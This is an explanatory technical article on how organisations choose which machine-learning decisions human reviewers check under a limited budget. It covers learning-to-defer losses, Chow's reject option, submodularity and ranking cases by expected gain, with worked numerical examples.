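# Allocating a Limited Human-Review Budget Across AI Decisions

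## The problem of a limited review budget, and the terms needed

Organisations that let a machine-learning model make decisions often have people check some of its decisions. These reviewers cannot check everything, so someone has to choose which cases they see. Researchers study this allocation problem under several names, including algorithmic triage, learning to defer and classification with a reject option.

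Content moderation is a large example. TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and automated systems made 94.1% of those removals with no human review, as Social Media Today reported in August 2026. The company listed 3,738 human moderators for the region. If they had reviewed every removal, each moderator would have handled about 28,000 in six months, not counting the uploads that the systems examined and left up.

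Some of the automated decisions are wrong. In the half-year before, TikTok made about 112 million removals, 93.8% of them automated, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as accurate, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Taken at face value, the other 2.4% comes to some 2.5 million removals. Across all the platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions and won a reversal in 30% of them, by the count of the European Commission. (People appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so 30% is no estimate of the error rate overall.)

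Human moderators make mistakes too, and it isn't obvious whether they or AI systems make more. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports Meta's claim that its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans when they act against violating content. In the same article, Meta employees describe systems that fail on nuance and take down posts they shouldn't. Averages like Meta's 13% don't help much in allocating reviews, because the allocation should depend on how well the model and the reviewer would each do on a particular case.

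### The budgeted objective

Each case $x$ has a correct answer $y$ that nobody knows yet. The model gives an answer $m(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad an answer is. With the simplest loss function, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the model's expected loss on a case is its probability of error. A reviewer who takes the case gives an answer $h$ and has an expected loss defined in the same way.

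Deferral means handing the case to a human, whose decision replaces the model's. The router is the rule or model that decides whether this happens: $\pi(x)=1$ defers the case and $\pi(x)=0$ leaves it with the model. (Papers also call the router a rejector or a triage policy.) The review budget $b$ is the largest share of cases that people can check. Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, combine these into one problem:

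$$\min_{\pi,\,m}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\pi(x))\,\ell(m(x),y)+\pi(x)\,\ell(h,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)]\le b$$

The objective is to minimise the average loss over the whole stream, counting the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the reviewer's loss on the cases people take, without deferring more than a share $b$ of cases. The router and the model have to be optimised together, which is difficult because the best router depends on where the model is weak, and the best model depends on which cases the router leaves to it. An organisation that buys its model from a vendor can choose only the router.

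The reviewer's answer $h$ is random in this formula, because two reviewers may disagree about the same case. Okati and colleagues prove that, under squared error, replacing $h$ with the average answer gives the wrong total. Suppose that the correct severity score for a post is 3, and that half of the reviewers would give it 2 and the other half 4. The average answer is 3, which has a loss of 0, but each reviewer is off by 1, so deferring the post has an expected loss of 1. The difference comes entirely from disagreement among reviewers, so a router that uses the average answer will overestimate the benefit of review on the cases where reviewers disagree.

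Many organisations face a batch of cases instead of an endless stream: $n$ cases this morning and time for $k$ of them. If the model is fixed, write $M_i$ and $H_i$ for the expected losses of the model and the reviewer on case $i$. The task is to choose a set $S$ of at most $k$ cases that minimises

$$\sum_{i\notin S} M_i+\sum_{i\in S} H_i .$$

Adding case $i$ to $S$ lowers the total by $M_i-H_i$, the expected gain from review. The gain is negative wherever the reviewer does worse than the model. The batch version is also stricter than the stream version, which matters when scheduling reviewers. The batch version caps the number of reviews at $k$, while the stream version only limits the average share of cases reviewed to $b$, so a run of hard cases can push one day's share above $b$.

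### A cap or a price

An organisation can also replace the cap with a penalty $c$ for each deferral, and minimise the expected loss plus $c$ times the share of cases deferred. It then sends a case to a person whenever review would reduce the expected loss on that case by more than $c$.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, work through a deployment with such a price. A frozen classifier (one that nobody retrains) predicts for each day of the salmon migration season whether the Columbia River at The Dalles is warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm the fish. A missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 3 and an expert review costs 1. If the expert never errs, review lowers the expected cost when the probability of error is above 1/100 for a day labelled "safe", or above 1/3 for a day labelled "warm".

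Setting a price per review does not fix the number of reviews in advance. At these costs, a rule based on the classifier's own confidence sent 31.0% of the test days to the expert, and a separate error-risk estimator built by Yu and colleagues sent 44.0%. An agency whose one expert can review only a tenth of the days could not use either rule without changing it.

The price may be little better than a guess. Yu and colleagues call their cost ratio illustrative, and they vary the cost of a missed day from 1 to 500 units, which lowers the cut-off for a "safe" day from 1 to 0.002. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give a more general reason for avoiding a price: the harm of an error and the cost of abstaining may be in different physical units. For example, there is no agreed way to convert patient injuries into hours of a radiologist's time.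 A cap on reviews needs no such conversion because the staffing plan sets it, but it also stays the same however much harm one more review would prevent.

Franc and colleagues study a classifier that may abstain, and prove that a price on abstention and a limit on the share of abstentions lead to the same kind of optimal strategy. The classifier answers when its expected loss on a case is below a cut-off and abstains when it is above. If many cases sit exactly on the cut-off, it may have to answer a random subset of them. The cut-off is the price if there is one, while under a limit it is the value that uses up the allowance, and finding that value requires knowing the distribution of expected losses across cases. An organisation can also set both a price on each review and a cap on the number of reviews, in which case part of the cap may go unused.

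### Chow's reject option, and what a fallible reviewer changes

Setting a fixed penalty for each review came before setting a fixed review budget. C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in work on character recognition in 1957, and in 1970 analysed the trade-off between the error rate and the reject rate. A machine that reads characters can misread one, with a penalty of 1, or decline to read it, with a constant penalty $c$. Chow's rule is to decline whenever the probability of a misreading exceeds $c$.

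With two possible labels, let $p$ be the probability that the positive label is correct. The machine answers "positive" if $p>1-c$, answers "negative" if $p<c$, and rejects the case in between. If $c$ is 0.5 or above, the machine never has reason to reject, because the better of two labels is wrong at most half the time. At $c=0.2$ it answers "positive" for any probability above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out how little information this rule needs. A system only has to place each case on the correct side of the cut-off. Franc and colleagues have a related result for any cut-off, including one that a cap determines. A score is sufficient if it puts cases in the same order as their true expected losses, even if its values mean nothing by themselves.

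Chow's $c$ is the same for every case and doesn't depend on a human's answer. Okati and colleagues point out that most later work on classifiers that defer also assigns a constant penalty to deferral and has no expert make a prediction. When a real person takes the case, their expected loss on that case plus the cost of their time replaces the constant. The cases on which the model is least certain are then not necessarily the ones to hand over, because the reviewer may find them just as hard.

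The river deployment makes the effect easy to compute. For an expert who is right with probability $a$, Yu and colleagues put the expected cost of a review at

$$1+(1-a)\big(100\,p+3\,(1-p)\big),$$

where $p$ is now the probability that the day is warm. They assume that the classifier's probabilities are accurate and that the expert errs equally often on warm and cool days. Take a day with $p=0.51$. The classifier labels it "warm", so the only possible error is a false alarm, and leaving the label alone costs $0.49\times 3=1.47$ in expectation. A perfect expert costs 1, so review pays. An expert who is right 90% of the time costs about 6.25, nearly all of it from the risk of passing a warm day as safe, and review no longer pays. On a day with $p=0.49$ the label flips to "safe", the expected cost of leaving it alone jumps to 49, and even the 90% expert is well worth consulting at about 6.05.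 The classifier is equally unsure about both days.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) applies the same point to the outputs of large language models. It proposes that review priority should depend on how likely an output is to be wrong, whether a reviewer can do anything about it, how much it matters, and how much of the review budget the check would use. A queue ranked only by probability of error can fill up with errors that nobody downstream can fix.

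### Additive and submodular values

So far we have assumed that the value of reviewing a case doesn't depend on which other cases people review. This assumption can fail, and the mathematics of choosing cases depends heavily on whether it holds. Let $F(S)$ be the value of reviewing the set of cases $S$, such as the loss those reviews avert.

In an additive (or modular) function, the value of a set is the sum of fixed values for each case in it. Suppose a moderator can check three posts, P, Q and R, and value means the number of wrongful removals the checks correct. Checking P corrects two, checking Q corrects two others, and checking R corrects one more. Then P and Q together are worth 4, and all three are worth 5.

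Now change one detail. P and Q come from the same account, and one wrongful removal would come to light through either of them. Checking P corrects removals 1 and 2, checking Q corrects 2 and 3, and checking R corrects 4. The posts taken singly are worth 2, 2 and 1, as before, but P and Q together are worth only 3, and all three are worth 4. Q adds 2 if the moderator starts with it and 1 if P came first. This function is submodular: adding a case never helps more once the set has grown. Formally, whenever $S$ is contained in $T$ and case $i$ lies outside $T$,

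$$F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\ \ge\ F(T\cup\{i\})-F(T).$$

Every additive function meets this condition with equality, but some functions violate it. For example, if a reviewer can't understand either half of a contract without the other, checking one half adds no value, and then checking the other adds a great deal. The submodularity ratio measures how far a function violates the condition in this way.

The value of deferring a case to a person can depend on which other cases are deferred, even when the cases are unrelated. If the organisation refits its model to the cases that people do not take, each deferral changes the model and therefore the value of the next deferral. According to Okati and colleagues, earlier work by De and co-workers addressed the joint problem of choosing which cases to defer and fitting the model. For two standard kinds of model, that work reduced the problem to maximising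 approximately submodular functions.

Under an additive objective, the best set of a given size can be found by sorting the cases by value and taking the top ones. Under a submodular objective, finding it is NP-hard in general. This means that a method that solved every instance in time polynomial in the input size would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly. No one has found such a method. Trying every set is also impractical, since there are about $5.4\times10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 cases from 100 for review. However, NP-hardness describes the worst instances, and a small problem can still be easy to solve.

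### Six cases and two reviews

In an example small enough to work by hand, a model has decided six cases, and a reviewer has time to check at most two. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one.

| Case | Model error probability | Reviewer error probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.01 |

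With no review, the expected number of errors is 1.35. If the reviewer could take all six cases, it would be 0.83. Expected errors can be added across cases even if the errors are correlated. There are 15 possible pairs of cases to review. These calculations assume that somebody knows all twelve probabilities, that the reviewer is no worse on the second case than on the first, and that nothing the reviewer finds in one case bears on another.

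Researchers have developed four approaches to this kind of choice. Learning to defer trains the system on data that include human decisions so that it learns which cases to hand over. Ranking by expected gain leaves the model unchanged, estimates how much a reviewer would improve each output, and sends reviewers the highest-ranked ones. Joint selection uses a greedy algorithm, which repeatedly adds the case with the largest immediate gain to the review set until the budget runs out, and fits the model to the remaining cases. Capacity management accounts for the reviewer time each deferral uses, so the downside of deferring a case depends on the state of the system at that moment, as in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026).

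## The case for training a classifier to defer

The argument for learning to defer starts from the fact that a model's accuracy doesn't matter on cases that people will decide. A model of limited size can't fit every pattern in its data, so training should use its limited capacity on the cases the model will decide. To identify those cases, developers need a record of human decisions alongside the correct answers, which shows where people do better or worse than the model.

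*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer". In one of its examples, a model that looks for melanoma does badly on the kind without pigment, but it should still decide those cases if the doctor does even worse.

Their training loss lets the router output a probability of deferral, $\pi(x)$, instead of a yes or no:

$$\sum_i\big[(1-\pi(x_i))\,\ell(m(x_i),y_i)+\pi(x_i)\,\ell(h_i,y_i)\big].$$

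This is the objective from the previous section, computed on a training sample and without the budget. Because $\pi$ can vary smoothly, gradient methods can adjust the router and the model together. It is called a mixture loss because the system's output mixes decisions from the model and the reviewer, and the developers can train only the model. If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, the second term is a fixed penalty per deferral, and Madras and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to Chow's reject option.

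The experiments used records of criminal defendants and of patients, but no real judges or doctors. A second neural network with some extra information stood in for the human reviewer. In one test, this stand-in's predictions were flipped 30% of the time for one subgroup (younger defendants in one dataset, men in the other), which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best systems still used both, and were more accurate than either alone. The router deferred more often on the subgroup where the stand-in was reliable. So a router can learn from past decisions where a reviewer is unreliable, at least when the pattern is as crude as this one.

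The mixture loss has a serious fault, however. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tried a version of it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on its training images fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring always looked worse. Mozannar and Sontag also prove that the mixture loss is not consistent, meaning that minimising it does not necessarily minimise the true deferral loss, even in the limit of unlimited data.

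### "Defer" as one more class

Mozannar and Sontag replaced the mixture with a loss that is consistent. Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, and the true loss is 1 for a wrong final decision and 0 for a right one. Write $\eta_y(x)$ for the probability that label $y$ is correct given what the model can see, and $a(x)$ for the probability that the reviewer is right given the same information. The best possible model picks the label with the largest $\eta_y(x)$. The best possible router, when nothing limits the number of deferrals, hands over the case if

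$$a(x)\ \ge\ \max_y \eta_y(x).$$

Training can't search for this rule directly, because the 0–1 loss is flat almost everywhere and gives a gradient method nothing to follow. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer", written $\perp$, as class number $K+1$ in an otherwise ordinary classifier. The network produces a score $g_j(x)$ for each of the $K+1$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

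$$q_j(x)=\frac{e^{g_j(x)}}{\sum_k e^{g_k(x)}}.$$

For a training example with correct label $y$ and human answer $h$, the loss is

$$L=-\log q_y(x)-\mathbb{1}[h=y]\,\log q_\perp(x).$$

If the reviewer got the example wrong, only the first term is left, which is the usual cross-entropy loss for classification. If the reviewer got it right, the label and "defer" both count as good outputs, but the output probabilities must sum to 1, so giving more to one leaves less for the other.

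To find the minimiser, fix a case $x$ and average the loss over the possible labels and human answers:

$$-\sum_y \eta_y(x)\log q_y(x)-a(x)\log q_\perp(x).$$

This has the form $-\sum_j w_j\log q_j$, with weights that add up to $1+a(x)$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint that the $q_j$ sum to 1, gives $w_j/q_j=\lambda$ for every $j$. Each output is therefore proportional to its weight:

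$$q_y^*(x)=\frac{\eta_y(x)}{1+a(x)},\qquad q_\perp^*(x)=\frac{a(x)}{1+a(x)}.$$

The denominators are the same, so "defer" is the largest output exactly when $a(x)$ is at least as large as every $\eta_y(x)$, which is the best router's rule.

Two of the six cases from the previous section illustrate this, assuming two labels and accurate probabilities. In case A, the model is right with probability 0.55 and the reviewer with probability 0.60. The ideal outputs are 0.34 and 0.28 for the two labels and 0.375 for "defer", so the case goes to the reviewer. In case D, the model is right with probability 0.80 and the reviewer with probability 0.70. The ideal outputs are 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, so the case stays with the model.

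### What consistency leaves open

An obvious alternative is to train the model in the normal way, train a second model to predict whether the reviewer will be right, and defer whenever the second model's confidence is higher than the first's. Mozannar and Sontag use this as their main baseline and point out that it is also consistent. Consistency is therefore no reason to prefer joint training, and any advantage joint training has must arise because data or models are limited.

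With limited data, the theoretical guarantees are weak. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) bounds the number of examples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best deferral loss. Ignoring logarithms, the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ for the Mozannar–Sontag loss and as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a hypothetical method that minimises the 0–1 loss directly, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by 16 instead of 4. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for a loss of the same family that routes cases among fixed experts. If costs lie between 0 and 1 and the training loss is within $u$ of its minimum, the deferral loss is within $2\sqrt{u}$ of the best. A training loss 0.01 above its minimum therefore guarantees only that the deferral loss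 is within 0.2 of the best.

In practice the method did better than these bounds suggest. With 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert that always labeled five of the ten classes correctly, Mozannar and Sontag's system reached 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the baseline. They attribute the improvement partly to training one network instead of two.

Another of their examples shows the argument about limited models most clearly. Cases fall into two groups, and the reviewer classifies the larger group perfectly. The model and the router can each draw only a straight boundary, which can separate the labels well in the smaller group but not in the larger one. If developers train the model on all the cases, it will probably learn a compromise that separates the labels well in neither group. If training takes the reviewer into account, the model can fit only the smaller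 group, and the combined system makes as few errors as possible.

Mozannar and Sontag simulated 200 problems of roughly this kind, and joint training beat the baseline by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1). They used a modified loss that puts a weight $\alpha$ on the term $-\log q_y$ whenever the reviewer is right. The best setting was $\alpha=0$, at which the model learns no labels from the cases the reviewer gets right. With the original loss, $\alpha=1$, joint training only matched the baseline.

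The consistency theorem holds at $\alpha=1$ but not at $\alpha=0$. Suppose the reviewer is right 60% of the time whatever the label, and the most probable label has probability 0.9. At $\alpha=0$ the averaged loss gives "defer" a weight of 0.6 and that label a weight of $0.9\times0.4=0.36$. The minimiser therefore defers a case the model would get right 90% of the time. So the gain in this experiment, which is the most direct evidence for the capacity argument, came from a loss that isn't consistent.

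Realisable consistency is better suited to restricted models. Suppose that some model and router within the chosen classes make no errors when combined with the reviewer. A loss is realisable-consistent if minimising it within those classes then leads to a pair with no errors. The mixture loss lacks ordinary consistency, but Mozannar and Sontag prove that it has this property for linear models and neural networks. It isn't convex, though, so finding its minimum may be hard. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) train their deferral systems with newer realisable-consistent losses from Mozannar and co-workers (2023) and Mao and co-workers (2024). Realisable consistency gives no guarantee when even the best pair makes a few errors, which is nearly always the case with human reviewers.

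Charusaie and colleagues bound the most that joint training can gain over staged training, in which developers train the model for accuracy on all cases, freeze it, and then train the router. They measure the richness of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Let $d_m$ be the VC dimension of the model's class and $d_\pi$ that of the router's. For any classes with these VC dimensions, there is some population of cases and some reviewer for which staged training has an error rate at least $1/(d_m+1)$ higher than joint training. For the best-suited classes with these VC dimensions, the worst-case gap is at most $d_\pi/d_m$.

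A linear classifier on ten features has a VC dimension of 11, so joint training can gain 8 percentage points or more in the worst case. For a large neural network, the lower bound on this gain is negligible, and the upper bound is also small if the router is much simpler than the model. In a test on CIFAR-10, the advantage of joint training shrank as Charusaie and colleagues enlarged the classifier. The capacity argument is therefore good for small models but rather weak for large ones. A large enough model can be as good as the data allow on every case. Ignoring the reviewer during its training then does no harm, though the router still needs information about where the reviewer is good.

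### Adding the review budget afterwards

The consistent rule does not account for a review budget. It would defer five of the six cases in the earlier example, all but D, although the reviewer has time for only two. Mozannar and Sontag impose a limit after training by ranking the cases on the score $g_\perp(x)-\max_y g_y(x)$ and deferring the highest-scoring ones up to that limit.

At the minimiser, this score equals $\log\big(a(x)/\max_y\eta_y(x)\big)$, so it ranks cases by the ratio of the reviewer's probability of being right to the model's. But the expected gain from review is the difference between these probabilities, and the best router under a budget applies its cut-off to that difference. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability 0.60 and the model with probability 0.50 on one case, and the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.85 on another. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.16, so the score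 ranks the first case higher, even though review averts 0.10 errors on average in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Even a perfectly trained network can therefore spend a tight budget on the wrong cases if developers rank by this score.

Setting the budget after training can also hurt the model. If training assumes that the reviewer will take certain cases, the model may learn little about them, even though it will have to decide some of them when the budget is too small. Montreuil et al. and Pugnana et al. both cite findings that systems trained with consistent deferral losses underfit, meaning that they don't learn even their training data well. The formula for the ideal outputs may explain why. With a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, a label that is certain to be correct has a target of only $1/1.95$, or about 0.51, because the remaining 0.49 goes to "defer".

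Pugnana and colleagues found that penalising each deferral during training helps. On chest X-rays, a penalty of 0.2 raised accuracy by roughly 3% when the model had to decide 80% or 90% of the cases itself. An organisation with a small review budget should probably train with such a penalty from the start.

Comparisons between methods mean little unless the methods defer the same share of cases. On images that crowdworkers had labelled, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 96.3% of the time and the baseline 95.1%. But their system deferred about 48% of the images and the baseline about 21%, so an organisation that can review a fifth of its cases learns little from the higher figure. Their chest X-ray experiment is more useful because it compares the methods at equal shares. With a simulated radiologist who was always right on images showing a support device and right 70% of the time on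 the others, their method performed better at every share.

### Getting a usable probability from the "defer" output

To rank cases by expected gain, developers need a calibrated estimate of $a(x)$, meaning that the reviewer is right on about 80% of the cases where the estimate is 0.8. The extra-class method makes this awkward because its ideal "defer" output is $a/(1+a)$ instead of $a$. To recover the reviewer's probability of being right from an output $q$, developers have to compute $q/(1-q)$.

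This conversion magnifies small errors. An output of 0.45 corresponds to a reviewer who is right 82% of the time, and 0.48 to one who is right 92% of the time. At 0.5 the estimate reaches 100%, and at 0.6 it is 150%, which is impossible. The ideal output never exceeds 0.5, but softmax allows any value between 0 and 1, so the output of a network trained on real data can exceed 0.5.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, addressed this fault by changing the form of the loss. A one-vs-all system consists of $K+1$ separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one for "defer". Each score passes through its own sigmoid function, $\sigma(g)=1/(1+e^{-g})$, and the results don't have to sum to 1. With the logistic loss, the "defer" classifier incurs $-\log\sigma(g_\perp)$ when the reviewer is right and $-\log(1-\sigma(g_\perp))$ when the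 reviewer is wrong. Averaged over a case, this is

$$-a(x)\log\sigma(g_\perp(x))-(1-a(x))\log\big(1-\sigma(g_\perp(x))\big),$$

which is smallest at $\sigma(g_\perp(x))=a(x)$. By the same reasoning, the output for each label settles at $\eta_y(x)$. Picking the largest output gives the same deferral rule as before, but each output is now an estimate of a probability and can't exceed 1. Subtracting the largest label output from the "defer" output estimates the expected gain directly. With little data these estimates can still be wrong, of course.

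### How many human decisions the training needs

Training a router requires human decisions, which take staff time to collect before the system handles any live cases. The training-query budget limits how many of these decisions developers collect. It is separate from the review budget, which limits how many cases people check once the system is running. A router trained on only 500 human decisions may still defer half of all live cases, and one trained on a million may defer 1%.

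Staged training makes better use of scarce human decisions. Most datasets have correct answers for far more cases than any one reviewer has judged. A staged system can train its model on all of them and use the reviewer's decisions only for the router, while plain joint training can use only the cases that have both a correct answer and a reviewer's decision. Charusaie and colleagues found that staged training was more accurate on CIFAR-10 when few of the images had expert decisions. Joint training improved when they first trained the network on the other images, but it was still less accurate than staged training when expert decisions were scarce.

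Developers can also choose which cases to ask the reviewer about, which is called active learning. Charusaie and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with a set of hypotheses about where the reviewer errs. It sends the reviewer cases on which the remaining hypotheses disagree, then discards the hypotheses that the reviewer's answers contradict. Developers use a surviving hypothesis to fill in the missing human decisions, then train the model and the router on the completed data.

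Suppose cases lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the reviewer decides correctly below some unknown point and incorrectly above it. Having the reviewer decide a case in the middle of the stretch where that point could lie cuts the stretch in half, so ten decisions narrow it to about a thousandth of its length. In general, the number of human decisions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows roughly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with about $1/\varepsilon^2$ when developers pick cases at random. Charusaie and colleagues ran a small simulation on a similar line, with the unknown point at 0.3, and their algorithm needed fewer human decisions than joint or staged training to reach a similar error.

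The logarithmic bound depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that some pair of model and router, working with the reviewer, makes no errors. The second is that some function in the chosen class predicts exactly when the reviewer errs. A radiologist who reads the same X-ray differently on Monday and on Friday violates the second assumption, since no function of the image can predict both readings. Charusaie and colleagues think the method can be extended to cases where no pair is perfect, but they haven't proved it.

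When there are several experts, the standard training procedure queries all of them about every example. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) queries at most one. Its main algorithm keeps a set of candidate routers and drops any that do clearly worse than the current best. For each training example, it picks an expert at random, then queries that expert with a probability equal to the largest disagreement among the remaining routers about that expert's part of the loss. To correct for the sampling, it divides each answer's weight by the probability of having obtained it. This method limits queries during training, which is a different problem from dividing live cases among several reviewers with limited workloads.

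With $J$ experts, $T$ training examples and a finite set $R$ of candidate routers, the algorithm's final router has, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an expected training loss no more than

$$2(J+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\log\frac{2T(T-1)|R|^2}{\delta}}$$

above that of the best router in $R$. The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Take two experts, 2,048 candidate routers and $\delta=0.05$. After 10,000 examples the bound is about 1.04, so it guarantees nothing at all, and after 100,000 it is about 0.35. DeSalvo and colleagues also derive a sharper bound for the case where some router has zero loss.

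If the best router has zero loss, their bound on the number of queries grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and they can tighten it to logarithmic growth. Otherwise, the bound includes a term proportional to $T$ times the best router's loss, so the saving may disappear when no router is good. The analysis also assumes that at least one expert is right on every example.

On ten public datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of full querying with about 35–40% of the queries on two-class datasets and under 30% on the others. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one query per example, which alone cuts queries to 50% with two experts and to 4% with the 26 experts in the largest problem. The experts were simulated, each always right on one class and guessing on the rest. Human reviewers' skills are unlikely to divide so neatly.

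### When the reviewer and the model know different things

Deferral replaces the model's answer with the human's, so the information behind the model's answer is lost. Pugnana and colleagues construct an example in which this makes every router useless. Each case has two binary features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which together determine which of four labels is correct. The model sees only $x_1$ and the human sees only $x_2$.

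| $x_1$ (model sees) | $x_2$ (human sees) | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

If $x_1=0$, the model can narrow the answer to label 0 or label 1 but has to guess between them. If $x_2=0$, the human can narrow it to label 0 or label 2 and also has to guess. Each is right half the time on every case. If a router defers a case with probability $s$, the system is right with probability $\tfrac12 s+\tfrac12(1-s)=\tfrac12$, whatever $s$ is. A system that combines $x_1$ with $x_2$ is right every time.

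The example depends on the human guessing at random. Suppose instead that the human always guesses as if $x_1$ were 0, and so answers 0 or 1. This human is still right half the time overall, but always when $x_1=0$ and never when $x_1=1$. A router that sees $x_1$ can defer the cases with $x_1=0$ and leave the rest to the model, which makes the system right 75% of the time. A classifier trained to defer can learn this pattern from past human decisions, but the system still can't reach the 100% accuracy that comes from pooling the two features.

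Pugnana and colleagues therefore propose asking the human for information and feeding it into a second model, which makes the final decision. They tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays that physicians had annotated. When the second model received only a simulated physician's verdict of healthy or not, it did no better than ordinary deferral. When it received the share of physicians who had reported each of four conditions, accuracy rose by up to about 5%. The largest gain required human input on 90% of cases, and the system beat both the physician and the model alone only at 95% or more. Few organisations have the budget to review that many cases. The richer input also pooled the opinions of at least three physicians per image, so each consultation would take more staff time than a single verdict.

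Montreuil and colleagues let the system buy extra information for the expert, who still makes the final decision. The system has to choose the expert and the information together, before seeing the information, and a natural way of training it to do this is inconsistent. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 with no extra information. If developers multiply an exponential loss for choosing the expert by one for choosing the information, training in effect compares $2\sqrt{0.10\times0.90}=0.60$ with $2\sqrt{0.20\times0.20}=0.40$ and picks expert 2. Expert 1 loses because of its high cost with extra information, an option that nobody would use. Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate the error of each pairing of expert and information and then add the known fees, which they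 prove is consistent. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, their method had an average cost of 0.576 at one level of fees, against 0.584 for the extra-class approach. The improvement is small, and all the experts in the experiment were language models.

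## The case for ranking a fixed model's outputs by expected gain

Many organisations can't retrain the model they use, often because they bought it from a vendor. They therefore can't use joint training and can only choose which outputs people check. If the model is fixed and no review affects the value of another, the expected gains from separate reviews add up, so the best use of $k$ reviews is to check the $k$ cases with the largest positive expected gain. This solution is exact and takes little computation.

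### Why the ranking is exactly optimal

Write $g_i=M_i-H_i$ for the expected gain from reviewing case $i$, which is the model's expected loss minus the reviewer's. If people review the set $S$, the expected total loss is

$$\sum_i M_i-\sum_{i\in S} g_i .$$

The first sum is the same whatever $S$ is, so the task is to make the second as large as possible with at most $k$ cases. Number the cases so that $g_1\ge g_2\ge\dots\ge g_n$. Then for any set $S$ of at most $k$ cases,

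$$\sum_{i\in S} g_i\ \le\ \sum_{i\in S}\max(g_i,0)\ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(g_i,0).$$

The first step replaces negative gains with zero, which can't lower the sum. The second step holds because no $k$ numbers on a list add up to more than the $k$ largest. Reviewing the $k$ cases with the largest gains, except any with a negative gain, attains the right-hand side, so no other set does better. Finding this set only requires sorting the cases by gain.

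The proof assumes that the total loss is a sum over cases, that every review uses the same amount of the budget, and that the gains are known and independent of each other. It fails if the estimates are wrong or the reviews interact.

Yu and colleagues give a version of this proof and conclude from it that each extra review saves no more than the one before, so a manager can use the sorted list to see how much hiring another reviewer would save. They also conclude that the best set for a budget of 20 reviews contains the best set for a budget of 19, so the morning's choices are still right if a reviewer has an extra hour in the afternoon.

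For the six cases introduced earlier, the gains and the two possible rankings are as follows.

| Case | Model error probability | Expected gain from review | Rank by model error | Rank by gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1 | 3 (tied) |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.23 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.20 | −0.10 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.05 | 5 | 3 (tied) |
| F | 0.05 | 0.04 | 6 | 5 |

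If there is time for two reviews, ranking by the model's probability of error picks A and B, which lowers the expected number of errors by 0.30, from 1.35 to 1.05. Ranking by gain picks B and C, which lowers it by 0.48, to 0.87. Ranking by probability of error does worse because it uses one of the two reviews on case A, where the reviewer is almost as likely to be wrong as the model.

With three reviews, both rankings pick A, B and C, and the total is 0.82. With four, the risk ranking adds D, where the reviewer is worse than the model, and the total rises to 0.92. The gain ranking adds E instead, and the total falls to 0.77. Ranking by risk can therefore increase an organisation's errors when it hires more reviewers.

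### When risk and gain give different queues

The two rankings agree if the reviewer never errs. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, work out this case for a classifier with two labels and accurate probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the positive label is correct, the classifier errs with probability $\min(p,1-p)$. A perfect reviewer removes all of that risk, so the best policy is to review the cases with $p$ closest to 0.5. The order stays the same for a reviewer who errs equally often on every case, because subtracting the same error rate from every risk doesn't reorder them, but it does change where reviewing should stop.

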